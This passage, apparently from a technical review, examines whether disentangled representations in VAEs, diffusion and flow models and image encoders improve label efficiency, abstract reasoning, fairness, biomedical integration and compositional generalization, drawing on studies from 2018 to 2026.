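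They advised caution about this negative result, because the models they tested did not disentangle reliably and models trained with some labels might have done better. The ratio of accuracy with 100 labels to accuracy with 10,000 can also rank a worse representation higher. A representation that gives 45% accuracy with 100 labels and 50% with 10,000 scores 0.90, while one that gives 76% and 95% scores only 0.80. A representation with no useful information scores about 1, since more labels don't help a classifier that can only guess.

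In February 2026, Chi and colleagues used the same ratio, again with boosted trees, to compare their flow-matching model with four diffusion methods. These methods separate the factors much better than the VAEs of 2019. The table shows the share of accuracy kept with 100 labels alongside DCI disentanglement. FDAE is a diffusion method that divides an image's code into content and masks.

| Method | DCI, 3D Shapes | Accuracy kept, 3D Shapes | DCI, MPI3D-toy | Accuracy kept, MPI3D-toy |
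|---|---|---|---|---|
| DisDiff | 0.72 | 73.2% | 0.34 | 70.0% |
| FDAE | 0.92 | 74.6% | 0.53 | 74.5% |
| DyGA | 0.94 | 86.3% | 0.63 | 75.7% |
| EncDiff | 0.97 | 77.2% | 0.69 | 70.1% |
| Flow matching | 0.98 | 89.0% | 0.71 | 75.9% |

On both data sets, the most disentangled method keeps the largest share of its accuracy and the least disentangled keeps the smallest, but the methods in between follow this pattern less closely. EncDiff has a higher DCI than DyGA on both data sets but keeps a smaller share of its accuracy. On MPI3D-toy, EncDiff has twice the DCI of DisDiff but keeps almost exactly the same share. Flow matching's lead over DyGA on MPI3D-toy is well within the spread between runs. With 1,000 labels on 3D Shapes, every method keeps more than 92% of its accuracy.

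This result is more encouraging than the 2019 one, but it comes from five methods with different encoders and generators. Each percentage is relative to that method's own accuracy with 10,000 labels, so a method that keeps a higher percentage is not necessarily more accurate.

Much larger savings in labels appear in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), though for a looser kind of disentanglement. The paper measures how well a linear predictor can recover geometric information from the representations of neural networks trained on molecules and other arrangements of atoms. The information only has to be readable by a weighted sum, so rotating the variables would not change the result. The predictor explained 30% of the variance with 50 examples from a network called PaiNN, but only 26% with 2,000 examples from a different network, SchNet. However, the two networks differ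 in more than how they arrange information, and SchNet may hold less of it.

### Abstract reasoning puzzles

Recovering a single factor is easy, so van Steenkiste and colleagues chose a task that requires comparing factors between images. They used puzzles modeled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Each puzzle is a 3 × 3 grid of pictures with the last one missing, and the solver has to choose the right picture from six. In every row, one, two or three factors stay constant. For example, all three objects in a row might have the same color, while their sizes and positions vary. The researchers made plausible wrong answers by changing the right answer's factors until it broke the rule.

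They built the puzzles from 3D Shapes and from a version of dSprites with added colors and no rotation. The experiment had two stages:

1. Train 360 VAEs on the single pictures, without labels. The models covered β-VAE, AnnealedVAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and both versions of DIP-VAE, with six settings and five random seeds each on both data sets.
2. For each VAE, train ten reasoning networks that receive only its representations of the pictures. The reasoning network compares the pictures in pairs, adds up the results and gives each candidate answer a score.

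The reasoning networks trained for 100,000 steps on 32 new puzzles at a time, so they could not succeed by memorizing. Average accuracy reached about 80% on the dSprites puzzles and 90% on the 3D Shapes puzzles. Networks trained on raw pictures did poorly on average, and some never did better than guessing. Networks given the true factors did well after only a few steps, which shows how much a good representation could help.

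Van Steenkiste and colleagues found that during the first 20,000 training steps, the β-VAE and FactorVAE scores correlated strongly with accuracy on both data sets. DCI correlated slightly less, and MIG and SAP only weakly. Reconstruction error correlated with accuracy much less than the FactorVAE score did. By 100,000 steps, reconstruction error correlated strongly with accuracy and the disentanglement scores no longer did. They conclude that disentangled representations allow faster learning from fewer examples, and that a network with enough data can learn to cope with an entangled representation.

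"Fewer" examples here is still a large number. Training uses 32 puzzles per step, so the earliest measurement, at 1,000 steps, comes after 32,000 puzzles, and 20,000 steps use 640,000. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether disentangled representations help someone with a hundred labeled examples.

It does offer some evidence against the informativeness explanation. Most of the VAEs reconstructed their images well, so they had kept most of the information. The two scores that correlated best are also the ones that depend least on how precisely a factor's value is encoded. The FactorVAE score also predicted early accuracy among the half of the models with the best final accuracy, where a lower reconstruction error made little difference.

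Locatello and colleagues repeated the 3D Shapes experiment in 2020 with Ada-GVAE, the method that trains on pairs of images. Models with a lower loss on the pairs did better at the puzzles, but again only when the reasoning network had trained on few of them. That loss falls both when a model reconstructs well and when it separates the factors, so either could explain the result.

Estermann and Wattenhofer (2023), in *DAVA*, report that a score that doesn't reward informative codes also predicts success at such puzzles. The score, called PIPE, compares images decoded from the codes of real images with images decoded from codes whose variables are drawn independently of one another. A network then sorts the images into the two sets, and the score is 2 × (1 − its accuracy), so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. In one of their examples, a model that did not encode shape produced more convincing images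 from independent codes than a model with better reconstructions. Informativeness is therefore a less obvious explanation for the link with reasoning. But the link doesn't show that each factor needs its own variable, because PIPE cannot detect the rotated disc model, whose variables are independent and produce normal discs.

### What remains when informativeness is equal

Nai, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks*, reused the same puzzles to distinguish between the two explanations. They trained 360 VAEs of the kinds above and 360 models with BYOL, which has no decoder and no term favoring disentanglement. BYOL alters an image in two ways, for example by cropping it differently, and trains a network to give both versions similar representations. Earlier work had found that BYOL's representations are only weakly disentangled.

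For each of the 720 models, they trained five reasoning networks of the earlier design and five transformers, for a total of 7,200 networks. Training lasted 10,000 steps of 32 puzzles each, within the period when van Steenkiste and colleagues had seen an advantage. They measured informativeness by how accurately a linear model could predict the factors.

The best BYOL models did slightly better at the puzzles than the best VAEs. Across all the models, informativeness predicted accuracy better than disentanglement did, and disentanglement added little among models with closely matched informativeness. Nai and colleagues also say that the earlier study underestimated how well a linear classifier can recover the factors, which made informativeness look less important than it was.

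Informativeness, as Nai and colleagues use the term, depends on how easily the factors can be read off as well as on how much information is present. If a model mixes size and hue in a nonlinear but reversible way, no information is lost, but a linear classifier does worse. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees doesn't affect the linear classifier's performance. So their finding is that a reasoning network needs factors it can read off easily, and that it matters much less whether each factor has its own variable. This fits the molecular results and the logistic regression in the disc example. Sparse learners and trees may still benefit from separate variables. The finding doesn't rule this out, because neither of the reasoning networks tested is restricted to a few inputs.

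### Fairness

Locatello and colleagues suggested in the 2019 study that fairness might be a better reason to want disentanglement than data efficiency. Suppose a classifier must classify discs by size, regardless of hue. An engineer can withhold the hue variable if size and hue are separate, but not if they are combined in the 45-degree mixtures, and a classifier that uses the mixtures can be unfair without anyone intending it. A tree that makes one split on u₁ will classify 84% of discs as large if their hue is one standard deviation above the average, and 16% if it is one standard deviation below, although half the discs in each group are actually large.

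*On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Abbati and colleagues, 2019) examined this question. According to Estermann and Wattenhofer's summary, disentangled representations seem to make later predictions fairer. Accuracy matters to such a comparison. In the disc example, a classifier that uses both mixtures correctly gets every disc right, so hue has no effect on its judgments. Unfairness in this example comes from a classifier's errors, so anything that makes the factors easier to predict will tend to reduce it.

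### Tissue samples and molecules

Biomedical researchers often have two kinds of data about the same object and want to separate the information common to both from the information specific to each. This is disentanglement into two or three large subspaces, and researchers don't expect the individual variables within them to be meaningful.

In August 2026, Ostermaier, Ruyter and colleagues tested the idea on tumor tissue in *Disentangled Shared Representations Improve Morpho-Transcriptomic Integration*. Their data paired a microscope image of each small spot on a slide with a measurement of which genes were active there. There were nearly 100,000 spots, from seven slides of colorectal cancer and ten of glioblastoma, a brain cancer. They compared ordinary models with versions that add private latent variables, and always tested each model on a slide it had not trained on. The shared part had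 32 variables in every model, and the training settings matched where possible.

Disentangled VAEs were on average better than other VAEs at predicting gene activity from the image and image features from the genes. With 200 genes from the colorectal slides, disentanglement raised the correlation between predicted and measured activity from 0.42 to about 0.48, averaged over the 50 best-predicted genes. But plain PCA on the image features also reached 0.48, so disentanglement mostly made up for the standard VAE's poor performance.

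The second family of models learns by matching each image to the gene measurements from the same spot. The ordinary version follows CLIP, a method for matching pictures to captions. The disentangled version, disSSL, adds a penalty on information that only one kind of data contains. The penalty's weight is also called β, but it is different from the β of a VAE. After correction for multiple tests, eight differences between CLIP and disSSL were statistically significant, and CLIP had the better average in all eight. Five of them involved the strongest penalty. Three comparisons between VAEs were also significant, all in favor of disentanglement. Every significant result came from the glioblastoma slides, but the test had little chance of detecting a difference on the colorectal slides because there were only seven.

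Ostermaier and colleagues then trained linear classifiers to identify the tissue type and local mix of cells in the colorectal samples. Disentangled VAEs did better than ordinary ones when they trained and used the classifier on the same kind of data, but worse when they trained a tissue-type classifier on codes from one kind of data and applied it to codes from the other. DisSSL generally matched or beat CLIP up to a moderate β, but the best β varied with the task and the number of genes. The matching models gave better classifiers than the VAEs throughout, a more consistent difference than disentanglement made.

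*An Information Criterion for Controlled Disentanglement of Multimodal Data* (2024), which introduced disSSL, applies it to drug screening, where one kind of data is a drug's molecular structure and the other is its effect on cells. One data set covers 1,661 drugs. The paper uses the shared part of the representation to match molecules to their effects. It checks the private part by measuring how much better the two parts reconstruct the data together than either does alone. If the private part only repeated the shared one, combining them would bring no improvement, so this measure directly tests for the redundancy that disentanglement should remove.

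Results on predicting the properties of molecules are more favorable. *DMMRL* (2026) combines three descriptions of a molecule: a text string, a graph of its bonds and its shape in space. An earlier model, SGGRL, used the same encoders but trained the three representations to agree. DMMRL instead divides each representation into a shared and a private part, and it achieved the best results on five of seven benchmarks. The encoders therefore can't explain its improvement over SGGRL. However, the change in training affects more than disentanglement, so this comparison doesn't fully support the paper's conclusion that separating the features matters more than better encoders.

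### Skin lesions from an unfamiliar clinic

A medical classifier should also flag images that differ from its training images, so that a doctor can check the result. In *Decodable but Not Accessible*, Tran (2026) tested whether stronger disentanglement helps with this. The classifiers were trained to diagnose skin lesions on one collection of images, ISIC 2018, then tested on whether they could flag images from another, PAD-UFES-20. Each classifier separates features of the lesion from features of the context, such as how the picture was taken, and a penalty pushes the two sets of features to be orthogonal. Tran compared 13 trained models with a penalty weight of 0, 1 or 5, all with the same design and 16 variables for the lesion.

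The usual way to flag an unfamiliar image is to measure how far its representation lies from those of the training images. Tran evaluated this with the AUROC, which here is the probability that a random PAD-UFES image is scored as less familiar than a random ISIC image; guessing gives 0.5. The standard distance gave about 0.40 at every penalty weight, so PAD-UFES images tended to score as more familiar than ISIC images. Seven other familiarity scores did little better. Only one, based on the classifier's confidence, rose with the penalty weight, from 0.43 to 0.51.

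The same 16 variables still contained information that could help tell the two collections apart, although an unsupervised distance could not use it. New classifiers that Tran trained on these variables with labels reached an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.81, and the penalty weight again made no clear difference.

The training explains part of this failure. All 13 models, including those with no orthogonality penalty, were also trained to make the two collections indistinguishable, and they saw unlabeled PAD-UFES images during that training. An ordinary network did far better, with an average AUROC of 0.83 for the distance-based scores, but it had 2,048 variables and a different design, and Tran tested only one such network. The experiment shows that a stronger penalty doesn't restore the warning signal, but it can't establish whether disentanglement removed it.

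### Which gains survive a fair comparison

A convincing test would hold the amount of information and the model size fixed and vary only how the factors are arranged. The studies meet this standard to different degrees.

| Task | Effect of more disentanglement | Same informativeness? | Same model size? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors from 100 labels, VAEs | No reliable gain | No | Yes |
| Factors from 100 labels, diffusion and flow | More accuracy kept, with exceptions | No | No |
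| Puzzles, van Steenkiste and colleagues | Faster early learning, little effect later | Roughly | Yes |
| Puzzles, Nai and colleagues | Little gain | Yes | Only among the VAEs |
| Tumor tissue | Gains and losses | No | Shared part only |
| Molecular properties | Gain on most benchmarks | No | Same encoders |
| Unfamiliar skin images | No gain | Roughly | Yes |

The best-documented gain is in early learning on the puzzles, but it shrinks to little when the representations being compared are equally informative. The clearest losses are in the tissue models, where strong penalties seem to remove information that the task needed. With plenty of labels, performance depends mainly on whether the representation contains the factors and little on how they are arranged.

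Researchers could test whether putting factors in separate variables helps without training any new generative models. They could randomly rotate a well-disentangled representation and train the same learner on the original and rotated versions with the same labels. Both versions would hold the same information in the same number of variables. Logistic regression with a squared penalty would do equally well on both, so any advantage for the original would have to come from learners biased towards using few variables at a time.

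## Do disentangled representations help with combinations never seen in training?

Someone who has seen red circles and blue squares can recognize a red square at first sight. Researchers have hoped that disentangled representations would let models do the same. If one latent variable holds color and another holds shape, a red square is only a new pairing of two familiar values. This could greatly reduce how much a model has to learn, since six factors with ten values each have 60 values in total but a million combinations.

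The argument needs three components to cope with the new pairing:

- The encoder must give the picture the code for "red" and the code for "square".
- The decoder must draw a red square from those codes, although it has never received them together.
- A later predictor, such as a shape classifier, must still read "square" from a code that also contains "red".

A model can be perfectly disentangled on every training image and fail at any of these.

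*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports an encouraging early test in which a VAE reconstructed handwritten digits in forms missing from its training data, such as thick sevens and narrow zeros. But Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* that the test did not vary the degree of disentanglement, so an entangled model might have done just as well.

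### Squares that never appear on the right

Montero and colleagues removed three different sets of images from dSprites, training new models each time:

- One small group. They split each of the five factors into three ranges, which gives 243 groups, and removed one of them, small ellipses in one corner at certain angles.
- A whole range. They removed every square in the right half of the picture, about a sixth of the images. The models still saw squares on the left and other shapes on the right.
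- Everything in the right half. This tests extrapolation, and even a perfectly disentangled model has no familiar values to recombine.

They trained ordinary VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with several penalty strengths, and a decoder that received the true factors directly. All of them could reconstruct the small missing group, whatever their disentanglement score, but none could reconstruct the other two sets. Where a square was missing, the entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while the more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape that the training data included there. The decoder with the true factors had a lower error, but it didn't draw the squares either. The results were the same on 3D Shapes, where the training data left out the oblong shape in half of the colors.

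Training on reconstruction alone might do little to make a model learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore added a composition task, in which the model is given two images and must produce one that combines them, for example with the shape from the second and everything else from the first. The table shows the reconstruction error (lower is better).

| Missing from training | Disentanglement | Error on training images | Error on missing images |
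|---|---|---|---|
| One small group | 0.96 | 37 | 14 |
| A whole range | 0.71 | 50 | 346 |
| Values beyond the training range | 0.82 | 32 | 19,139 |

They conclude that both entangled and disentangled models generalize to images that closely resemble the training images. A much larger study of networks trained with labels, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025), supports this. It varied how many factor values a test image shares with its nearest training image, while keeping the amount of training data fixed. If the test image is a small blue cube, an easy split might include small red cubes in training, while in a harder split the nearest training image might share only the color.

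Over more than 5,000 training runs on six data sets, accuracy mostly rose with this overlap. Almost every network was perfect on familiar combinations, but none could properly handle new values. Attribute Invariant Networks, which build in the separation, improved accuracy by 23.43% over standard networks. They needed 16% more parameters, while a design with a separate network for each factor needed 600% more.

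### Encoder, decoder or predictor

The decoder failed to draw new combinations even when given the true factors, so a perfect code is not enough. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) found in *Lost in Latent Space* that encoders fail too. They used the composition task to train highly disentangled models, then examined the codes for combinations missing from training, such as squares on the right. The encoder often placed these codes among those of combinations it had seen. On MPI3D the codes were displaced less, but they were still more scattered than those for familiar images.

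Montero and colleagues also tested the encoder separately in two ways. First, they trained it with labels to output the true factors, and it still gave wrong values for the new combinations. Second, they trained a whole model on every combination, froze its decoder, and retrained only the encoder on data that left some combinations out. The encoder failed again, although the decoder could generate images of the omitted combinations.

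In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) compared 17 approaches on four data sets, training more than 2,000 models. For the four approaches meant to disentangle the factors (β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, SlowVAE and PCL), they trained a small network to predict the factors from the frozen representation. For the others, they trained a network directly on labels, in some cases after pretraining it on a large collection of photographs. The test images contained new combinations of factor values, values between those seen in training, or values outside that range.

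Models with higher DCI disentanglement predicted the factors better (Pearson correlation 0.63), but the disentangled models did worse overall than the networks trained directly on labels. Schott and colleagues computed DCI on test images as well as training images, which makes the correlation weaker evidence that disentanglement helps. If an encoder represents new combinations incorrectly, both its DCI and its accuracy will tend to be lower.

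They then gave the small network an oracle representation that was disentangled even on the test images, up to the order and sign of the variables. With this representation, the network explained at least 99% of the variance in the factors. It could handle the new images once their codes were right, which again suggests that the encoder was the source of the failure. This is consistent with the failure of the decoder that received the true factors. Reading size from a code that already contains it is easy, while drawing a square in a new place requires knowing how shape and position together determine the pixels.

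When one factor had a value outside the training range, the encoders usually predicted a value for that factor closer to the training average but still got the other factors right. For a heart larger than any in training, an encoder might underestimate the size but predict the position correctly.

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020) tested the two kinds of shift separately in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*. They trained 1,080 β-VAEs on simulated images of a robot finger and a colored cube, using pairs of images for half of the models. They then trained predictors to recover the joint angles and the cube's position and rotation from the codes. In the first condition, the encoder had seen all eight cube colors but the predictor had seen only some of them, in one case only red. In the second, the encoder was given images unlike those it had trained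 on, showing either cubes in four new colors or the real robot in photographs.

When the colors were new only to the predictor, models with higher disentanglement scores made smaller errors. The relationship was strong for boosted trees and mild for neural networks. The rotated disc model shows why the predictor matters. A tree trained only on discs of average hue (z₂ = 0) can predict their size perfectly as √2 × u₁, without using u₂. For a disc whose hue is one unit above average, that rule overestimates the size by one unit. A linear regression that keeps its weights small would use u₁ and u₂ equally and still predict the size correctly.

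Disentanglement helped much less when the encoder was given new colors, and it made almost no difference with real photographs. Adding noise to the training images helped considerably in both cases. With noise, the predictors located the cube in real photographs with an average error below 5% of its range along each axis, although the encoder had been trained only on simulated images.

A predictor can learn the wrong rule even when the variables are separate and the encoder is good. Mahon and colleagues give the example of training data without yellow circles. A shape classifier can learn from this data that "yellow" is evidence against "circle", and the rule causes no errors until a yellow circle appears.

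### Factors that affect the same pixels

Models can handle some combinations that are missing from training. When Montero and colleagues removed certain pairings of floor color and wall color from the 3D Shapes training data, their models still encoded and reconstructed those pairings correctly. The models also handled new pairings of object shape and background color in MPI3D. In both cases, the factors control different pixels, so a network can learn each one separately. Other factors, such as shape and position, jointly determine the same pixels, so the network has to learn how they combine. Montero and colleagues call these factors interactive.

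CascadeVAE, which has both discrete and continuous latent variables, still failed to place squares on the right, which suggests that shape is not difficult simply because it is discrete. A VAE with learned Lie-group transformations succeeded with floor and wall colors but failed when the factors interacted. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) examines whether these models fail because they do not segment a picture into its elements and so cannot change one property of an element without disturbing the rest.

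Interaction can't be the whole explanation, though. A model trained on pictures of a single circle that was never in the middle still correctly encoded circles in the middle, even though horizontal and vertical position also interact, because they affect the same pixels. The model had a spatial broadcast decoder, which copies the latent code to every pixel and adds that pixel's coordinates. The same design failed when Montero and colleagues used two shapes and removed only one of them from the middle.

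### Decoders that add up memorized pictures

Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, studied how a decoder handles coordinate pairs absent from its training data. The decoder receives x and y and must draw one blurred spot at that position in an N × N image. The training data leave out a square region, in the middle or in a corner, but still include every individual value of x and y.

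*Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) notes that the earlier negative results came from VAEs that represent each factor with a single number. Liang and colleagues therefore tried several codes, including one number per coordinate and one vector of length N per coordinate. With every code, the decoder largely failed in the missing region and drew several spots where there should have been one.

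The decoder had memorized its training pictures. Asked for a spot in column 14 and row 14, it roughly added the spots it knew from column 14 to those it knew from row 14. Liang and colleagues describe this with a measure of how similar the decoder treats two positions:

K = κₓ + κᵧ − κₓκᵧ

Here κₓ is 1 if the columns match and 0 otherwise, and κᵧ is defined the same way for rows. K is therefore 1 if either coordinate matches. A single spot at the right place requires both coordinates to match, which is the product κₓκᵧ. The input encoded x and y separately, but their effects on the network's activity overlapped more in later layers.

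The remedy is to make the network turn each coordinate into a picture-sized representation before combining them. Liang and colleagues did this in two ways. In the first, every value of x and y has its own N × N array, and a penalty favors arrays of low rank, which can be built from a few row and column patterns. The arrays then become stripes, running in one direction for x and the other for y, and the spot belongs where the stripes cross. Without the penalty, the same architecture had the lowest error on positions seen in training and the highest on new ones.

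The second way changes the training data instead. Trained only on pictures of single stripes, the decoder drew a plus sign at new positions. Once it had also seen some spots outside the missing region, it drew proper spots inside that region. With this mix, the data needed to reach 90% accuracy grew in proportion to N, compared with N³ for training on spots alone. Doubling the width of the picture therefore doubles the data needed instead of multiplying it by eight.

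This may also explain why the broadcast decoder could place a circle in the middle, since it too works with pixel-level coordinates. But position is an unusually convenient factor because a stripe can show x without y. Redness can't be isolated this way, since any picture that shows it must also contain a colored region. Liang and colleagues do not claim that their approach works universally, and they leave tests on standard disentanglement data sets for later work.

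### Must the components be linear and orthogonal?

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the opposite end and ask what a representation must look like if new combinations do work. They consider a fixed encoder and linear classifiers that read each concept from its output. They set three requirements:

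1. Divisibility: the classifiers can express every combination of concepts.
2. Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of combinations are right about all of them.
3. Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give every image the same probabilities.

Their theorem covers k concepts with two values each. A permitted subset can be any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Alternatively, it can be one combination plus k others that each differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold and the classifiers train by gradient descent on the usual cross-entropy loss, the representation of a combination c must be a sum with one part per concept:

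z(c) = u₁(c₁) + … + uₖ(cₖ)

The change in z from switching one concept must also be perpendicular to the change from switching any other. This requirement applies to directions in the representation, unlike the orthogonality constraint on VAEs and flows, which applied to effects on pixels.

The proof uses the known result that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. Given stability, every training point must then lie exactly on the margin, so changing the color, for example, cannot change the score for shape. This implies the additive form and the right angles. The converse also holds under the same conditions.

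The angle between the directions for two concepts can determine whether a classifier handles new combinations of them. Suppose blue circles lie at (0, 0), red circles at (1, 0) and blue squares at (−0.71, 0.71). If the changes in color and shape add, red squares lie at (0.29, 0.71). A color classifier trained on the first three groups puts its boundary at a horizontal coordinate of 0.5, halfway between blue and red circles, so it labels red squares blue. If blue squares were at (0, 1) instead, the color and shape directions would be perpendicular, red squares would be at (1, 1) and the classifier would label them correctly.

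The example also shows that "necessary" depends heavily on the stability requirement. If the angle between the two changes is 100 degrees instead of 135, the red square is at (0.83, 0.98) and the classifier is still right. When the changes are of equal length, the classifier is right whichever of the four combinations is missing, and only the probabilities vary. Correct answers therefore don't require exact right angles, and real uses rarely require classifiers trained on different sets to give identical probabilities.

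The theorem also doesn't require each factor to have its own latent variable. The rotated disc model meets the theorem's requirements because each of its codes is the sum of a size part and a hue part that point in perpendicular directions. The theorem therefore supports a geometric form of disentanglement that remains under any rotation.

Uselis and colleagues found this predicted geometry only partly present in pretrained image encoders, including CLIP, the similar SigLIP, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of separate parts explained about 40–60% of the variance in the relevant directions, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for different concepts had an average cosine similarity (0 means perpendicular) of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

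They also trained linear classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. On all three data sets, classifiers did better on the new combinations when the encoder was closer to additive. A generally stronger encoder could be both more additive and better on new combinations, so the correlation doesn't establish that additivity causes the improvement. The encoders were also frozen after training on enormous collections of images, which may have included the combinations withheld from the classifiers. The test therefore resembles the easier of Dittadi and colleagues' two conditions.

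### Binding each value to a role

Montero and colleagues suggested in 2021 that a model may need a mechanism for joining separate factors while keeping them independent. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, build one from tensor products, which resemble the symbol–value pairs of the HRR model. An object is

O = Σⱼ rⱼ ⊗ fⱼ

where rⱼ is a role, such as color, fⱼ is its value, such as red, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The roles are perpendicular vectors of length 1, so multiplying O by the color role returns exactly "red", without the noise that the HRR model has to clean up. The attention layer works in three steps:

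1. Find stored objects with a given value in a given role, such as yellow in the color role.
2. Extract the value of another role, such as shape.
3. Transform that value and attach it to a role in the output.

One such layer was tested on a version of the composition task with red squares, squares on the right or large shapes on the right missing from training. Averaged over five seeds, its error on the missing combinations was lower than that of one layer of ordinary attention or a residual network. This was still true when each object had an extra component to make two factors interact.

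However, the experiment uses no images. The layer receives the true factors, already sorted into roles, and most of the task is replacing one value and copying the rest, which the architecture is designed to do.

The interaction between shape and color is also an odd test. Each shape-color pair has its own vector of random numbers. If those numbers are independent, a model can't infer the vector for a red square from other pairs, such as a red circle and a blue square, though it can copy the vector when a red square appears in the input. The interaction between size and position is a fairer test because it adds the two codes and rescales the result, and a model could learn that rule from other pairs.

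Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz say the next step is a learned encoder that works from pixels. Montero and colleagues trained this kind of encoder with the correct labels, and it still misplaced the squares missing from training.
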